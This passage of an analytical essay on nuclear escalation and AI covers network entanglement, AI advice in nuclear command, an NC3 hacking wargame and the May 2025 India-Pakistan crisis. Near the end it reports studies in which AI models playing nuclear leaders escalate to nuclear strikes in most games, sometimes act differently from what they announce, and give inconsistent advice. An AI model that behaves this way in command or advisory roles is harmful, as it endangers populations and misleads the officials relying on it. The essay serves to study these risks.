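| **Nuclear and conventional networks entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| **Networks separate** | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Separate nuclear networks look safe in Hersman's account because an attack on a purely nuclear system has an obvious meaning. Schneider points out that the attacker also knows exactly what it is hitting. If such a network depends on a few hubs, a state that wants to strike first has a clear target. The separate networks of the Cold War reduced the risk of misunderstanding but left warning dependent on a few valuable satellites.

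She expects the loss of one sensor to matter less today because modern sensors are numerous and overlap, unless that sensor is the only source of a warning. This may be true of some American early-warning satellites, which had little coverage to spare in 2014. She worries more about the centers that process all the data, and most of all about false data. If operators discover that someone has tampered with a system they don't fully understand, they may stop trusting any of its data. AI can help fill in for missing sensors, but complex algorithms also make that loss of trust more likely.

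Schneider's table lists hypotheses, and she does not measure any country's actual network. It is still useful because it shows how opposing views of entanglement can both be right. Sharing systems can make a disarming attack harder to plan but also make a misunderstanding more likely.

### AI that warns and advises

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, and it covers only the decision itself, not the warnings, intelligence and advice that leaders would rely on to make it.

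Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks these omissions matter most. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many conventional systems feed information into them. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but considered its use in neighboring systems "all but certain".

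An error could spread far through such connections. An image-recognition model might miscount missile launchers for a conventional headquarters. A second model might then use the count as if it were correct, and an analyst might ask a chatbot to summarize the result. By the time the summary reaches nuclear planners, nobody may remember that a machine produced the original number. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants the military to study how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions.

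Christopher Ford, who was a senior State Department arms control official in 2020, is more optimistic about advice from AI. He calls the Biden–Xi promise "low-hanging fruit", since few leaders would want to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He mentions one partial exception, the Soviet Perimeter system, which was apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal if nuclear strikes had cut off the military leadership. An American president warned of an attack may have minutes to choose from a few prepared options. AI might let the president ask for a different option, such as one that spares certain targets, and see its likely effects. Ford says a president advised by AI should be compared with that hurried president, not with one who has days to consult experts.

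Ford and Shanahan disagree less than they seem to. Ford is thinking of a tool that the president knows is AI, while Shanahan is most concerned about AI whose influence leaders can't see.

Ford expects greater danger where conventional war meets nuclear deterrence. Military AI would presumably learn to win the conventional fight, and the best target might be a command post that also controls nuclear missiles. Speed makes such a mistake harder to catch. According to press reports he quotes, the Pentagon's Project Maven lets an operator approve 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Hersman describes a form of entanglement in which the victim misreads the attack, and in Ford's version the attacker may not realize what it has attacked either.

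### Where they part

People disagree about the ladder partly because they want different things from it. If it is only a list of options, amending it is enough, and Johnson and the three students suggest sensible amendments. Hersman's case for replacing it depends on treating it as an assurance that leaders will recognize each stage of a crisis in time. Adding rungs would not be enough to provide that assurance, because both sides would also have to agree on where the rungs are.

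Whether ambiguity leads to haste or caution may depend on who faces it. Jaffery's optimism is most convincing for a government planning an attack, which has time to imagine how badly its rival might react. But a government that has just lost a satellite has less time and less information. An attacker's caution also does little good if the attacker doesn't know that the target has a nuclear role.

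Johnson and Schneider put different weight on politics and technology. Johnson argues that technology affects escalation by changing what leaders believe about their rivals. He observes that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures, so a capability can cause alarm before it exists. Schneider starts from what an attacker can physically do to a network. Her approach is better at identifying weak points, but a data center is as vulnerable in a quiet year as in a crisis, so politics has to explain why a crisis would escalate suddenly at one moment and not another.

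Hersman says least about the hardest question, which is how harm in the gray zone would lead to nuclear use. A panicked launch to save the arsenal is possible, but Kroenig and Massa give good reasons to doubt it. A state could also decide in advance that such harm justifies a nuclear response. The Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar has proposed that Pakistan redesign its nuclear thresholds, and Jaffery suggests that new red lines could include social unrest and massive cyber attacks. The 2018 American nuclear policy also allowed a nuclear response to a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack". But a published red line gives a rival some warning, which makes the escalation less like a wormhole.

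An accident is the most plausible link, because it doesn't require anyone to think nuclear war is a good idea. A government that suspects tampering with its command system might put its forces on alert and let local commanders launch without further orders. A false message or faulty reading could then lead one of them to launch by mistake. Schneider describes this sequence, and even Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts and delegated authority could plausibly raise the risk of an accident. Somewhat reassuringly, Schneider finds that people have so far tended to be very cautious about acting on nuclear alarms that might be false.

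## What wargames, a real crisis and AI simulations show

### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Researchers can't stage a nuclear crisis to see how frightened leaders behave, so they use games. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

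Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbor wanted a disputed region. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising there, sent in security forces and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilized its nuclear forces, and players learned it was considering using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario.

The researchers varied only the cyber threats to NC3. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams were in both situations or in neither.

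| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81 percent of all teams went on alert and 9 percent used nuclear weapons. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so the figures for nuclear use represent only a handful of teams.

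The teams with only a weakness were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario, although they should have been the quickest to fire if "use it or lose it" were right. Their players doubted that their own weapons would work when ordered, which was a reason not to start a nuclear war. In the first scenario, 60 percent of them said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the second. No team's written plan gave fear of the weakness as a reason for nuclear use. This is good evidence for Kroenig and Massa's view that a frightened government would hold back.

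Some teams reacted to the weakness more dangerously, by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. In the milder scenario, one team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy used them or successfully attacked the team's NC3. Such orders ease the pressure to strike first but raise the risk of an accidental launch.

Holding the cyber weapon made teams bolder. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams that had the weapon and no weakness used it, and 82 percent did in the second. Many players thought it less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert. Having it also encouraged teams to plan attacks on nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned to disable the enemy's nuclear forces relied on the cyber weapon, often together with other attacks such as air strikes. More than 30 percent of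 the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. The briefing had warned that nobody knew how long the weapon would work, and almost the same warning had made players facing the weapon cautious.

These results come close to Hersman's idea of a wormhole. Nearly half the teams that held only the cyber weapon attacked the enemy's nuclear command early in the crisis, and many players considered such an attack fairly safe. Another team ordered nuclear retaliation for the same kind of attack at the same stage. If those teams had faced each other, a covert hack could have led to a nuclear launch without a large conventional war in between.

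But the teams never faced each other, and nobody responded to their plans, so the game can't show how a crisis unfolds. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The two countries were equals, so the game didn't test Hersman's worry about small arsenals. The teams with a weakness had only heard about it from their intelligence services and had not actually lost a satellite or a command post.

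### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought from May 7 to May 10, 2025. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), this was only the third case of serious, deadly fighting between two nuclear-armed states, after the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 and the Kargil war of 1999. For a later study, McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from the two countries. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

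| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 22 | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies any role. |
| April 23–24 | India suspends the treaty on sharing the Indus rivers and expels Pakistani diplomats. Pakistan halts trade, closes its airspace to Indian aircraft and warns that diverting the water would be an act of war. |
| May 7 | India strikes nine sites that it calls terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft. |
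| May 7–9 | Pakistan sends waves of drones over India on two nights. Indian drones attack Pakistani air defenses. |
| Night of May 9–10 | Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles. India strikes at least eleven military sites, including major air bases. |
| May 10 | The two armies' heads of operations agree on a ceasefire by telephone. |

Several of these steps were new. India had never fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan had never fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. Neither had used drones to do serious damage to the other. India's first strikes also reached deeper into Pakistan's Punjab heartland than any since 1971.

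The crisis still escalated in steps. Fifteen days passed between the killings and the first Indian strikes, and most observers expected India to respond. India avoided military targets on the first day, then hit air defenses, and attacked air bases only on the last night. Both sides kept some limits throughout. No manned aircraft is known to have crossed into the other country's airspace, and ground troops exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. Each side was sometimes surprised by the other's choices, but McClafferty concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Her interviewees were not the decision-makers, so her conclusion reflects how the two policy communities understood the crisis.

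The fighting also counts against Hersman's "new nuclear paradox", in which conventional war between nuclear powers becomes less likely as they compete in the gray zone. An attack that India blamed on a Pakistani proxy led to the heaviest conventional fighting between the two countries in decades. Snyder's older paradox fits better, since both governments seem to have believed they could fight a limited conflict without causing a nuclear war. McClafferty notes that most Pakistani experts reject this reading, because Pakistan's nuclear policy is also meant to deter conventional attacks.

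### What the false stories did

Disinformation was far worse than in 2019, and some of it concerned nuclear weapons. According to one rumor, India had bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. The Indian Air Force denied it, and the Stimson Center found almost no evidence for it. The hoax did not require AI, since at least one of the videos offered as proof came from another conflict. A story like this could do great harm in a crisis, but Pakistan's leaders were best placed to know whether anyone had bombed their site.

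Official falsehoods probably mattered more. Pakistan denied sending drones on the night of May 7–8, so when Indian drones hit Pakistani air defenses the next morning, the Pakistani public saw fresh aggression rather than what India considered a measured reply. Some members of Pakistan's elite privately complained that their government should already have hit back. The denial may therefore have made it harder for Pakistan to stop.

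Early on May 10, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which landed in India. There is no sign that this happened. The Stimson Center offers two explanations. Pakistan may have wanted an excuse to launch its own ballistic missiles, in which case it had decided to launch before making the false claim. Or it may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack, which would be closer to what Hersman fears. Neither explanation has been proved, and no public evidence shows that a false story changed any leader's decision.

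The crisis partly supports Hersman's warning about "disinformation racing". Both governments again claimed victory, and India would not say whether it had lost aircraft. But the Indian Air Force, which critics had accused of exaggerating its success in 2019, this time released satellite images of nine of the eleven sites it said it had hit.

### How near the nuclear level it came

Open nuclear threats were rarer than in many earlier crises between the two countries. On the morning of May 10, reports spread that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defense minister denied the reports a few hours later.

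The crisis also involved physical entanglement. One of the air bases India struck that night, Nur Khan, is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. The division's offices are more than a kilometer from the base. Indian media later reported that Indian intelligence had intercepted messages suggesting Pakistan feared attacks on its command systems. If so, a conventional strike raised the kind of fear that Hersman describes. Pakistan responded by striking Indian bases with conventional weapons, and about six hours after the strike on Nur Khan, its head of operations tried to telephone his Indian counterpart.

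The crisis quickly drew in the United States. On May 8, Vice President J.D. Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving alarming intelligence, he telephoned India's prime minister to warn of a dramatic escalation. Accounts of the intelligence differ. McClafferty cites a report that India seemed to have launched a cruise missile, while the Stimson Center suggests that Washington might have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. Hersman expected small nuclear states to pull a great power into their crises, as happened here. It is still unknown whether either government took greater risks because it expected American help.

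### AI models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. On each turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ.

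The models chose from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw each option's description but not its number. Payne also gave any action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The models generally climbed through the rungs in between. In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning a limited strike on a military target. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

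Deadlines changed the models' behavior, especially GPT-5.2's. In half its games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never went beyond moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, it typically peaked close to a final warning before all-out nuclear war. In one game, it went from a conventional offensive to multiple nuclear strikes in a single turn, skipping eight rungs of the escalation ladder. An accident then turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened. GPT-5.2's only other all-out nuclear attack was also caused by an accident, after it had chosen a final warning. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive.

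These jumps were sudden, but they were not wormholes in Hersman's sense. The models chose to threaten or launch nuclear strikes, though accidents made some of these actions worse, and they were already far above the gray zone when they did so. Their options included no disinformation campaigns or cyber attacks, so they could not have jumped from the gray zone to the nuclear level.

The rules also encouraged large jumps. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was bigger. The side with more territory at the deadline won, so a losing player had a strong reason to gamble on the last turn. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, in some of which the model's country or government faced destruction. The games are better evidence that a deadline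 can make a cautious model reckless than that real crises skip rungs. Newer models have since replaced all three used in the games.

A larger study suggests that the results depend heavily on the setup. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios in many versions and asked for a single recommendation each time. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

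Standalone answers can't show whether a crisis would escalate step by step or skip steps. But Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and for 24 percent of the questions a model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes something milder. In 11 percent of cases, its answers to the same question included both a nuclear option and no escalation. This matters for Shanahan's worry about AI advice that reaches leaders unnoticed, because an official who asked only once would not know that the model might give the opposite answer if asked again.
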